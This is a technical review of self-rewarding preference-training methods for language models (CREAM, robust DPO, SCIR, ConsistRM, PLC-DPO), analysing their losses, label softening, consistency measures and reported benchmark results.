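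A ceiling on the margin limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct the label. In the earlier example of a model that preferred its own wrong answer to a sum, plain training widened the margin to 30. With $C=0.8$, the target margin would be 13.9, still in favour of the wrong answer. The ceiling limits the total margin across rounds only if the loss, like the implicit reward, always measures change from M0, as the paper's notation suggests. If the loss measured change from the current model instead, each round could add another 13.9.

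The target also concerns only the difference between the two answers. Wang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with DPO-style training, the chosen and rejected answers often both became less probable while the gap between them grew. They expect the same tendency here, and the softened label doesn't prevent it.

The reversed copy of the DPO loss creates the target at which training stops. Multiplying the loss by $C$ without adding the reversed copy would reduce the weight from 0.269 to 0.215 at a margin of 10, and from 0.047 to 0.038 at 30. The weight would never change sign, so training would have no stopping point. Wang and colleagues compare this scaling to using a smaller learning rate. It should have even less effect in their set-up because they train with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor in the loss mostly cancels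 out.

### Ties and flipped labels

Training towards a probability such as 0.8 instead of 1 is called label smoothing, and researchers had applied it to preference pairs before CREAM. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) describe a version by Mitchell (2023) called conservative DPO. It puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the label and $\varepsilon$ on its reverse, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that the user believes to be flipped. CREAM has the same loss with $\varepsilon=1-C$. It adds a way to set $\varepsilon$ from the model's own rankings, which saves a search over values.

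Smoothing suits ties better than flipped labels. If people would prefer one answer 60% of the time, a target of 0.6 accurately describes the pair. But suppose that in a large group of similar pairs, one answer is always clearly better and 80% of the labels are correct. With plain DPO, the average target for the better answer would be 0.8. Smoothing every label to 0.8 lowers that average to 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is further from the correct target of 1.

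Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO is biased in this sense, and they propose a loss that corrects in the other direction. Their robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss where conservative DPO adds it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. Its gradient weight is larger than plain DPO's by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, whereas the conservative weight is smaller by $\varepsilon$. If one label in five is flipped, these differences are +0.33 and −0.20.

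They tested the methods by training GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They started with 10,000 clean training pairs and flipped the labels on a random 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, a separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Plain DPO averaged 0.88, and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, did slightly worse at 0.83. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, which was as good as training on clean labels.

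It doesn't follow that CREAM should switch losses.

 

Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random and at a known rate, but errors in self-generated labels may share a bias, and their rate is unknown. Training more strongly on such labels would reinforce any shared bias along with the correct preferences. CREAM's more cautious approach is safer when the origin of the errors is unknown, but the model learns less from correct labels.

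### When the reversed label gets more weight

Both of these earlier losses assume that fewer than half the labels are flipped. Similarly, the weight $C_\lambda$ in Theorem 3.3 falls towards 0.5 as the penalty grows but never goes below it, because a penalty for confidence can at most make the model give both responses an equal chance of being preferred. The $C$ in the algorithm can fall below 0.5.

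The difference comes from an approximation. Lemma 3.4 takes $\lambda$ to be the share of answer pairs on which the two models disagree. They then agree on a share $1-\lambda$, so the expected value of tau is $(1-\lambda)-\lambda=1-2\lambda$, and $(\tau+1)/2$ has the expected value $1-\lambda$. For small $\lambda$ the theorem's weight is also close to $1-\lambda$, and the algorithm uses $1-\lambda$ throughout. The two soon part company:

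| Share of pairs in disagreement ($\lambda$) | Weight in the theorem | Weight in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

When $C$ is below 0.5, the reversed label outweighs the original and the target margin is negative. At $C=0.39$ and $\beta=0.1$, the margin is −4.5, so the model learns to prefer the answer it has just ranked last. No positive penalty strength in the theorem corresponds to a value of $C$ below 0.5.

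Wang and colleagues defend reversing a pair when there is evidence that its label is backwards. Disagreement between two models is poor evidence of this. It suggests that at least one model is unreliable, but gives no reason to trust the older one, and low agreement could also mean that the newer model has learned something. They also argue that $C$ will rarely come near 0, since the previous model would have to reverse the newer model's ranking, from ABCDE to EDCBA, on prompt after prompt. But the reversed label already gets more weight than the original once $C$ falls below 0.5. Using the theorem's own formula, or keeping $C$ at 0.5 or above, would avoid the problem.

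The paper also defines $\lambda$ inconsistently. Equation 3.8 defines it as twice the probability that both models prefer the first of two sampled answers, which is the share of pairs on which they *agree*. Under that definition, the penalty would be strongest when the models agreed most. Only the definition in Lemma 3.4 fits the algorithm, so equation 3.8 probably has one preference sign reversed.

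### The first round compares two different scores

The rate could fall below 0.5 in practice, most likely in the first round. In that round, the current model is M1 and the previous model is M0, which is also the reference model. M0's implicit reward is therefore zero for every answer and can't be used to rank them. Wang and colleagues instead use plain log-probability, $\log\pi_0$, for M0's ranking, while M1's ranking still uses the implicit reward, $\log\pi_1-\log\pi_0$. In their published instructions for the first round, the reference model is on when M1 ranks the answers and off when M0 does.

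These two scores tend to disagree by construction, because $\log\pi_0$ counts in favour of an answer in one and against it in the other. Take a short and a long answer, with invented numbers:

| | Short answer | Long answer | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under M0 | −40 | −80 | Short |
| Log-probability under M1 | −38 | −74 | Short |
| Implicit reward of M1 | +2 | +6 | Long |

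Both models assign the short answer a higher probability, but the algorithm compares the first row with the third and records a disagreement because the gap in log-probability shrank from 40 under M0 to 36 under M1. It would record an agreement only if M1 assigned the higher probability to the same answer as M0, and by a wider gap.

Answer length makes such shrinking likely. M1 generated the answers, so on average it gives each token a higher probability than M0 does. These gains add up, so the ranking by implicit reward tends to favour longer answers. Each extra token also lowers an answer's log-probability under M0, so the ranking by that measure tends to favour shorter ones. This is inferred from the formulas and the published instructions; the paper doesn't report testing it.

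The reported rates fit the inference. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.39 for the step from M1 to M2, which they call the initial rate. For 46% of the 9,592 prompts, the rate fell between 0 and 0.4. Unrelated rankings would average 0.5, and chance cannot explain a shortfall of 0.11 across so many prompts, so something made the two rankings systematically opposed. Wang and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable and say that training at this rate doesn't rely heavily on reversed preferences, although the reversed label gets a weight of 0.61.

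It is not certain which models the 0.39 figure compares. Another table in the paper gives 0.73 for CREAM's M2 against M1, which looks like the same entry, and both tables give 0.92 for the next step. If training did use 0.39, the first round on balance pushed the model against its own ranking. Accuracy still rose in that round, which learning from the more reliable labels would not explain.

From the second round onwards, the comparison uses the same kind of score for both models, an implicit reward measured against M0. Part of the increase from 0.39 to 0.92 may therefore come from the change in scoring rather than from better judgment by the model.

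## What agreement weighting did in experiments

Wang and colleagues tested CREAM mainly on Llama-3 and Llama-2 models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the 3,400 seed examples from Open Assistant to produce M1, then trained it for two self-rewarding rounds. The roughly 21,000 prompts for these rounds combined the seed prompts with questions from the training splits of five benchmarks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (reasoning about social situations) and GSM8K. The team removed the answers, so the model had to rank its own responses without access to the correct ones. They then evaluated the model on the test splits of the same benchmarks.

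The model therefore practised on the kinds of question it was later tested on. A gain shows that the loop can help on a task whose questions are available in advance, which is a narrower claim than Yuan's about following instructions in general. Scoring is by exact match, so a model can also gain or lose points by changing how it presents its answers.

The main comparison is with the plain loop, which also ranks responses by implicit reward but treats every label as certain. A third method, Oracle, takes its rankings from InternLM2, a separate reward model, and from the known answers to the training questions. Wang and colleagues included it to show how well self-rewarding could do with accurate labels.

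| Average accuracy (%) | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (fine-tuned only) | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Plain loop, M2 | 80.99 | 48.00 |
| Plain loop, M3 | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| CREAM, M2 | 81.72 | 48.83 |
| CREAM, M3 | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| Oracle, M2 | 83.09 | 58.86 |
| Oracle, M3 | 82.12 | 59.35 |

On Llama-3, CREAM gained 3.13 points over M1, while the plain loop gained 0.47. On Llama-2, CREAM finished more than 10 points ahead of the plain loop, but nearly all of that gap came from the plain loop's collapse. CREAM lost half a point in the first round and finished only 1.16 points above M1.

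Small differences in these averages mean little. The five test sets have between 500 and about 2,400 questions each, so their average has a standard error of roughly half a point, not counting variation between training runs. The published tables give one figure per setting and no measure of that variation.

The team also had GPT-4o compare answers from the Llama-3 models directly. CREAM beat the plain loop in both rounds, and its share of wins and ties against Oracle rose from the first round to the second.

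### The comparison with Oracle

CREAM's M3 beat Oracle's M3 on Llama-3 even though Oracle had much better labels. About nine-tenths of the difference comes from GSM8K, where Oracle fell from 80.82% to 76.04% in its second round while CREAM reached 81.73%. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the two are almost level (83.79% for CREAM and 83.64% for Oracle). Oracle's best overall average came after one round and is within 0.3 points of CREAM's M3.

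Oracle trains with plain DPO, so it has no target margin. Its maths results fell in the second round, which suggests that full-confidence training can hurt performance even when the labels are good. The paper does not include a run of Oracle with softened labels, which would have tested this.

On Llama-2, Oracle gained 10 points and CREAM about one. Most of the available improvement therefore depended on better labels and couldn't come from softening, which adjusts the confidence in the model's own labels.

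In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the model's own labels but calculated the consistency rate $C$ against Oracle's ranking instead of M0's. After one round, Llama-3 averaged 81.58%, against 81.72% with M0's ranking, and Llama-2 averaged 50.16%, against 48.83%. When Oracle chose the labels, Llama-2 reached 58.86%. So for Llama-2, a good reward model added about 9.5 points as a source of labels and a little over one point as a source of $C$. This is roughly what one would expect from the algorithm, because $C$ is a single number per round and can carry very little of the reward model's information.

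### Six rounds on Llama-3

The strongest evidence for CREAM comes from running both methods for longer:

| Average accuracy (%) | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The plain loop was below its starting point by M4 and then fell faster each round. By M6 it had dropped on every benchmark, including by 19 points on GSM8K. CREAM peaked at M4 and lost less than a point over the next two rounds, and its GSM8K score was highest at M6 (82.49%). The final gap of 14 points between the two methods is far too large to be noise, and about 12 of those points come from decline that CREAM avoided.

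Five rounds of about 9,600 prompts each required about 48,000 prompts, more than twice the 21,000 that the paper describes. The later rounds probably reused prompts, which would make overfitting more likely and the test harder. Reuse would also make the plain loop's collapse weaker evidence about training with a steady supply of new prompts.

Someone with a labelled validation set could stop the plain loop at M2 and keep its 80.99% accuracy, which is 2.66 points below CREAM's peak. CREAM's practical advantage is larger when nobody can measure accuracy during training, because they wouldn't know when to stop the plain loop.

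### Which part does the work

CREAM softens the labels and uses the data to set the amount of softening in each round. The ablations on Llama-3 help separate the effects of these two steps. All figures are averages at M3.

| Variant | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain loop | 80.71 |
| Ensemble of three judges, lowest reward counts | 80.98 |
| Plain loop, DPO loss × 0.5 | 81.10 |
| Fixed $C$ | 81.29 |
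| Plain loop, DPO loss × 0.25 | 81.32 |
| Ensemble of three judges, mean reward counts | 81.34 |
| KL-style penalty | 81.81 |
| Separate $C$ for each prompt | 82.24 |
| CREAM | 83.37 |

Scaling the loss down has little effect, as expected, since it mostly acts like a smaller learning rate. The team also tried negative weights, which train the model against its own labels. Even a weight of −0.25 left the model unable to write fluent sentences.

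To get better labels from ensembles, the team trained three versions of the model at different learning rates in each round and ranked every answer by the lowest or the mean of their three rewards. Neither ranking method helped much. The three versions came from the same model and data, so they probably shared most of their mistakes.

The comparison with a fixed $C$ matters most because it keeps the softened label and removes only the measurement. CREAM's lead of about two points suggests that measuring the rate helps, but it doesn't show that agreement picks out good labels. Over two rounds, CREAM uses two values of $C$, while the fixed version uses one value twice. A well-chosen schedule with more softening in one round than in the other might do just as well without comparing any rankings. The measurement would then provide a reasonable schedule without a search.

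The results also vary more than this account would predict. Besides Kendall's tau, Wang and colleagues tried Spearman's coefficient, another standard rank correlation, and TopOrder, which checks only whether both models pick the same best and worst answers. At M3, the average was 83.37% with Kendall's tau, 82.14% with Spearman and 81.41% with TopOrder. All three measures affect training only through the value of $C$. Kendall and Spearman usually behave much alike on five answers, yet their results differ by more than a point. Either training is very sensitive to the exact value of $C$, or runs vary by about a point by chance. If runs vary that much, the smaller differences in the ablation table can't be trusted, and even the two-point lead over a fixed $C$ needs repeating.

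### Did the model learn from more reliable data?

Wang and colleagues explain CREAM's success by saying that it helps the model learn from more reliable preference data. That can't explain its first-round gain of 0.73 points over the plain loop at M2, because CREAM doesn't favor some pairs over others in that round. Both methods start from the same M1, which ranks its answers in the same way and produces the same kind of pairs with the same labels, and CREAM then applies one value of $C$ to all of them.

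The version with a separate $C$ for each prompt best fits the explanation about reliable data, because it could select among prompts. But it did worse than the version that used the average $C$, by 0.56 points at M2 and 1.13 at M3. Noise in the individual rates may explain this, as Wang and colleagues argue.

The threshold experiments support the same conclusion. The team applied ordinary DPO to prompts whose own agreement rate exceeded a threshold and CREAM's softened loss to the rest, so a higher threshold left fewer prompts with fully confident labels. The M3 averages were 81.34%, 81.78%, 82.27%, 82.32% and 83.38% at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy rose as the softening spread to prompts on which the two models mostly agreed. If agreement identified labels that deserved full confidence, keeping those labels fully confident should not have reduced accuracy.

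With five answers and no ties, the agreement rate moves in steps of 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.9 only prompts with identical rankings kept hard labels. The result matched CREAM's almost exactly. A small group of labels may need no softening, but exempting it brought no benefit. The simplest reading of these results is that Llama-3 benefited from softer labels overall.

More reliable data could still contribute from the second round onwards. By then each method has its own M2, and a better M2 may label its answers more accurately. To check this, the team collected pairs of the models' own answers, had GPT-4o mark the better one, and measured how often each model agreed with GPT-4o. They also used RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known labels. CREAM's models ranked more pairs correctly than the plain loop's on both tests, although no model got more than about 70% right. So the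 labels probably did improve because of the gentler training in the previous round. The causes are hard to separate, since a model that answers science questions better would probably also judge the answers better.

### The consistency figures

CREAM also made successive models agree more, as the paper's comparison of their rankings shows:

| | Plain loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| M2 against M1, consistency rate | 0.39 | 0.73 |
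| M2 against M1, same best and worst answer | 3% | 19% |
| M3 against M2, consistency rate | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| M3 against M2, same best and worst answer | 12% | 59% |

Chance would give a rate of 0.5, and the best and worst answers would both match 5% of the time. The plain loop's M2 therefore agreed with M1 less often than chance, even though it had just trained on M1's labels. Its rankings partly reversed from one round to the next, a sign of instability that CREAM removed.

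Agreement may have increased partly because a target margin keeps each model closer to its predecessor. Two models that differ less will rank answers more similarly, whether or not the rankings are right.

The 0.73 conflicts with the initial rate of 0.39 given for CREAM elsewhere in the paper. The 0.39 is the "M1 - M2" average in a table showing the distribution of individual prompts' rates in each round. The average for "M2 - M3" is 0.92.

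According to the instructions for Wang and colleagues' published code, the round that turns M1 into M2 compares M1's ranking with M0's, since M2 doesn't exist yet. If the labels in the distribution table refer to training rounds, then 0.39 is the agreement between M1 and M0, and both tables can be right about the first step. But the next entry should then be the agreement between M2 and M1, which is 0.92 in the distribution table and 0.73 in the other. If the labels refer to pairs of models instead, 0.92 fits but 0.39 doesn't.

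No single reading fits both numbers, so at least one entry is probably a mistake. The counts behind the 0.39 imply a standard deviation of about 0.21. The plain loop's entry for M2 against M1 is 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.21, while CREAM's is 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.18. The authors may have put the plain loop's figures in CREAM's row by accident. That would explain the conflict but leave the value of $C$ in the first training round unknown. Only the original ranking files or a rerun of the code could settle it.

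Average agreement in the later rounds was 0.87, 0.89 and 0.81, according to the distribution table. It was lowest in the last round, when accuracy was slipping, but accuracy also rose in one round when agreement fell and fell in another when agreement rose. Agreement did not track accuracy closely enough here to be used to decide when to stop training.

### Prompted judges in small models

CREAM normally uses the implicit reward, but Wang and colleagues also tested its correction with a prompted judge on Llama-3. Without the correction, the average fell to 77.17% at M3, three points below M1. CREAM's softened labels prevented this drop but did not measurably improve on M1, ending at 80.59%. Only GSM8K improved clearly, from 78.39% to 81.05%. A different remedy, which distils the judge's scores into the model instead of training on hard labels, ended at 79.49%.

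This test put prompted judging at a disadvantage, because the seed set the paper describes contains conversations but no judging examples, which Yuan's much larger model had needed. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on judging examples and got a similar result. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ordinary answers and 2,000 judging examples, then ran three rounds with 4,000 prompts each.

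| Mistral-7B, length-controlled win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| External reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |

The prompted judge's early gain had vanished by the third round. On RewardBench it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, even though Zhou and colleagues excluded pairs it scored equally. When training started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the judge was right about 60% of the time. Over three rounds, that model's ordinary win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, but its answers nearly doubled in length, and its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.52% to 24.01%.

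The implicit reward did better in both papers, although the theory behind it doesn't strictly cover the first round of either experiment. The first model in each had trained only on example answers, not preferences, so its implicit reward measures how much that fine-tuning raised an answer's probability. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a model already trained with DPO. In Zhou's experiment, the implicit reward brought no gain in the first round but improved the model in the next two, after preference training had begun. We would expect this if the early labels were weak, though a single run can't establish that they were.

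### Added ability and avoided decline

Wang and colleagues also ran CREAM on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, without adjusting any settings, and on the version of Llama-3 that Meta had not trained for chat. Measuring each method's M3 against the M1 it started from separates what CREAM added from what it prevented:

| Model | M1 average (%) | Change, plain loop | Change, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
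| Llama-3, chat version | 80.24 | +0.47 | +3.13 |
| Llama-2, about 7B | 49.35 | −9.27 | +1.16 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 55.41 | −6.08 | +2.05 |
| Llama-3, not trained for chat | 34.52 | +1.03 | +8.15 |

For both Llama-2 models, CREAM mostly prevented losses in accuracy. At 13 billion parameters, the plain loop cut GSM8K accuracy from 36.09% to 20.77%, while with CREAM it was 36.62%. More than half of CREAM's small overall gain came from OpenBookQA alone, where accuracy rose from 67.40% to 73.20%.

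The 8-point gain on the non-chat model is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. That model scored 4.02% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning and 51.25% after fine-tuning on 3,400 conversations. It can't have learned that much arithmetic from them. More likely, it learned to finish a solution and present the result in a form the scoring accepts. M1 still scored only 26.51% on SIQA, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three options, so it probably still had trouble with the format. Some of CREAM's later improvement on the multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore come from better formatting. The rise on GSM8K from 51.25% to 56.48% is more likely to reflect better ability, because M1 could already produce acceptable answers there.

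The chat version of Llama-3 therefore gives the best evidence that CREAM added ability. It started with high scores on all five benchmarks, so formatting can't have held it back much, and CREAM raised each score by 2.6 to 3.8 points.

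## Other checks on self-made labels

CREAM's successive models came to agree closely, yet none ranked more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. The main objection to using agreement to check labels is that models with a shared bias agree even when they are wrong.

Suppose two judges each label 70 of 100 pairs correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 49 pairs and both are wrong on 9, so they agree on 58 pairs, and 84% of those labels are correct. If instead every mistake comes from a shared bias toward longer answers, the judges agree on all 100 pairs, so dropping the pairs they disagree on removes nothing and 30 labels are still wrong.

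Most real cases lie in between. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{agreement}=1-2p(1-p)(1-\rho),\qquad \text{accuracy where they agree}=\frac{p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)}{\text{agreement}}.$$

With $p=0.7$ this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Pairs on which they agree | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
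| 0.9 | 96% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Two judges agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative. We can't identify this problem from the agreement rate alone, because two independent judges who are each right 98% of the time would also agree on about 96% of pairs.

A check on a self-made label is more useful when its errors are more independent of the label's errors. CREAM checks labels against the model's predecessor, which scores answers in the same way. SCIR uses the same model but scores the answers by a different method. ConsistRM runs one judge many times and also uses its earlier verdicts. PLC-DPO and Reliability-Weighted DPO compare a label with the margin of the model in training. This comparison is a fairly independent check when the label came from an outside source, but it provides almost no check when the label came from the same margin.

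### Two scores from one model

Zhou and colleagues compared the prompted judge's scores with the implicit reward in their plain loop, which started from Mistral-7B and took its labels from the judge. The two measures disagreed on 50% of new pairs in the first two rounds and on 52% in the third, about the rate expected by chance.

This disagreement doesn't show that the implicit reward was bad. A judge that guesses at random disagrees with any other judge half the time, and this prompted judge was right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs. Disagreement was nearly as high (48% to 50%) on pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on. Zhou and colleagues point out that the implicit reward mostly reproduces the old labels on such pairs, so the disagreement there was largely between the current judge and the previous round's judge.

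SCIR (Self-Consistent Internal Rewards) trains the two scores to agree, and it trains the answers only on pairs where they do. M0 is the fine-tuned model here, and three rounds lead to M3. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and the algorithm picks two of them at random. Let $P$ be the probability that the first answer is better according to the implicit reward, $\sigma(\beta m)$, with the base Mistral-7B as the reference model. Let $Q$ be the probability that the prompted judge names the first answer. $Q$ is an average over four prompts, which use two wordings and show the answers in both orders. The consistency loss is

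$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb I(P>\tau)\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P)+H(Q)\big]+\mathbb I(Q>\tau)\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar Q)+H(P)\big].$$

A bar marks a value that the training step holds fixed. $H$ is the entropy, which is largest at 0.5. The switch $\mathbb I(P>\tau)$ is 1 if the implicit reward gives either answer a probability above $\tau=0.7$, and 0 otherwise, so only a confident score can teach the other one. The full loss is

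$$\mathcal L_{\text{SCIR}}=\mathbb I(\text{both scores prefer the same answer})\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}.$$

The algorithm recomputes both preferences at every training step. A pair can therefore drop out, come back or change direction within a round.

The entropy term is there to stop both scores from settling at 0.5, where they would agree trivially. It does more than that. The entropy cancels part of the divergence, leaving

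$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P)+H(Q)=-Q\log\bar P-(1-Q)\log(1-\bar P),$$

which is a straight line in $Q$. If $P$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.916 at $Q=0.5$, 0.500 at $Q=0.8$ and 0.223 at $Q=1$. The judge therefore learns to be certain of an answer that the implicit reward favours with only 80% confidence. CREAM responds to doubt by lowering confidence, whereas SCIR's loss raises confidence once either score passes 0.7. Nothing in the loss refers to the quality of the answers, and two scores that both always chose the longer answer with certainty would bring it to zero. SCIR has a separate length penalty on the scores, which Zhou and colleagues switched on in later rounds.

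| Length-controlled win rate (%) | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIR from Mistral-7B | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |
| SCIR from Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |

SCIR finished 9 points above the external reward model on Mistral-7B and 11 points above the plain loop with a prompted judge on the Instruct model. Its GSM8K scores barely changed on either model, and the answers from Mistral-7B grew from 953 to 1,941 characters.

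Agreement probably doesn't explain all of that lead. One of SCIR's two judge prompts is the one AlpacaEval uses, so the model was trained on the criteria of its own test. SCIR also compares two answers directly, while the plain loop's judge scores them one at a time. The ablation covers only the last round, starting from SCIR's own M2. Without the consistency loss, that round still raised the win rate from 18.49% to 22.69%. Without the rule that selects agreed pairs by the latest scores, it reached 22.43%. Removing either one left most of the last round's gain, though M2 had already had two rounds of consistency training.

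The RewardBench results are better evidence about the labels, because the benchmark's correct answers come from outside the loop. Even in the plain loop, labels on which the two scores agreed were more accurate than labels from either score alone. But on the Instruct model, the accuracy of the agreed labels gradually fell over the plain loop's rounds, while it rose under SCIR. However, each method could be scored only on pairs for which it produced a valid label, so the methods were tested on somewhat different pairs.

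### When agreement is the reward

Majority-vote training, such as Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), uses a model's agreement with itself as the reward. A judge that always prefers the first of two answers would earn the maximum reward because it always agrees with itself, but it would be right only half the time if the order were random.

He and colleagues saw this pattern in their maths experiments, where the vote reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in *ConsistRM* when they trained judges with TTRL. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.3% on RewardBench but fell from 78.8% to 74.2% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The average over five benchmarks rose by 0.8 points, which hides the loss. *ConsistRM* attributes the weak result to a growing bias in the labels late in training, but gives no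 figures for how often the votes agreed.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) is one of several attempts to strengthen majority voting. It describes self-agreement rewards in general as fragile, including the one in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), because the reward is tied so closely to the model it trains.

### Votes with a memory

ConsistRM trains a generative reward model, a judge that writes a critique of two answers before giving its verdict. The verdict $y$ is −1 if the judge prefers the first answer and +1 if it prefers the second. For each pair the judge writes $K=8$ critiques with verdicts, and the algorithm combines the current votes with a memory of the labels it gave that pair earlier:

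$$s_{\text{now}}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}y_j,\qquad s_{\text{mem}}=\text{average of the earlier labels},\qquad \hat y=\operatorname{sgn}(s_{\text{now}}+s_{\text{mem}}).$$

Each verdict that matches the new label $\hat y$ gets a reward of +1, and each that contradicts it gets −1. If the two scores cancel, the label is 0 and no verdict gets a reward.

For example, five votes for the second answer and three for the first give $s_{\text{now}}=0.25$. If the earlier labels were −1, −1 and +1, then $s_{\text{mem}}=-0.33$. The sum is slightly negative, so the label goes to the first answer, even though the second has more votes in the current round.

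This rule makes labels slow to change. Suppose a pair has one earlier label, which favors the first answer. If all eight votes now go to the second answer, the scores cancel and the pair gets a label of 0. On the next visit, the memory averages −0.5, so seven of eight votes are enough to switch the label.

The memory also reduces the reward for collapse. A judge that suddenly preferred the first answer every time would earn nothing on pairs it had always labelled the other way. This protection lasts for only one visit to each pair, because the new label of 0 enters the memory and dilutes the earlier labels. On the next visit, the collapsed judge would earn full reward on those pairs. Liang and colleagues trained for four passes over the data.

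The second part of the method rewards consistent critiques. A separate model turns each critique into a vector, and the algorithm ranks the critiques by their similarity to one another. A critique near the top of the ranking gets an extra 0.1 if its verdict matches the label. A response in an invalid format scores −5.

The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels. For comparison, Liang and colleagues ran the same kind of reinforcement learning with those labels.

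| Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Current votes only (TTRL) | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Votes and memory | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Votes, memory and critique reward (ConsistRM) | 71.0 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM beat training on human labels by about one point on both models. It had similar leads on Qwen3-14B (1.3 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (1.6). The human-label runs had no critique reward, and on the 8B model they did slightly better than votes and memory alone. The tables give one figure per setting, so leads of this size could be partly due to chance.

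The ablations on the 8B model help explain why the method works. Without the memory, the average fell to 70.4%, below the untrained model. Without the current votes, it was 72.3%. Under the formula, a label that depends only on the memory never changes, so the second variant presumably trained on the initial model's labels throughout. That it still did better than the variant with fresh labels suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the labels from drifting with the judge, and rather less from the extra information in new votes.

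The variant without memory also did worse than TTRL, though it differs mainly in having the critique reward. Rewarding similar critiques may be harmful when labels drift, because it strengthens whatever consensus the judge has reached. Replacing critique similarity with token-level confidence lowered Qwen3-4B's average on two benchmarks from 68.2% to about 65.5%, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the model becoming confident in wrong verdicts.

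Label accuracy rose from 80.25% at the start to 91.50% after 320 steps. Some of this gain may come from doubtful pairs dropping to 0 rather than from corrected labels. Removing the remaining wrong labels, which requires the human labels, lowered the final average from 73.5% to 73.3%.

ConsistRM relies on human labels more than its description suggests. Before training, the team removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This filter requires labels, since unanimous wrong verdicts otherwise look the same as unanimous right ones. It may have made the task harder for ConsistRM, because the unanimous mistakes stayed in the data, but it also concentrated training on pairs where the judge could still improve.

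One of the tests checks for position bias, in which a judge favours an answer because of where it appears. Repeated votes on the same ordering can't expose this bias because they may all share it. The test shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts the pair as correct only if the judge chooses the right answer both times. By this measure, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.9% on two benchmarks before training, 61.3% after training on human labels and 65.2% with ConsistRM. Swapping the order works as a check because order shouldn't affect the judge's choice. It can't detect a preference for length or a confident tone, because swapping doesn't change the answers themselves.

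Liang and colleagues tested the judge on fixed pairs of answers but didn't use it to train the model that writes the answers, so it is still unknown whether ConsistRM would stabilize the full self-rewarding loop.

### Correcting labels one pair at a time

CREAM softens every label in a round equally, while PLC-DPO and Reliability-Weighted DPO try to find individual wrong labels by looking for those that contradict the margin the model has learned so far. Both of these methods were built for preference data from outside the model.

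PLC-DPO standardizes each pair's margin with a running mean and standard deviation. Call the result $z$. It then divides the pair among three states, in which the label is right (clean), reversed (flip) or uninformative (tie):

$$q_{\text{clean}}\propto\pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad q_{\text{flip}}\propto\pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad q_{\text{tie}}\propto\pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}}.$$

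The $\pi$ terms here are fixed starting weights for the states, and the $\tau$ terms control how sharply the evidence separates them. With equal starting weights and both $\tau$ terms at 1, a pair with $z=-1.5$ would be 91% flip and about 5% each of the others. With $\ell(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, the corrected loss is

$$q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\max\{\ell(m),\ell(-m)\}.$$

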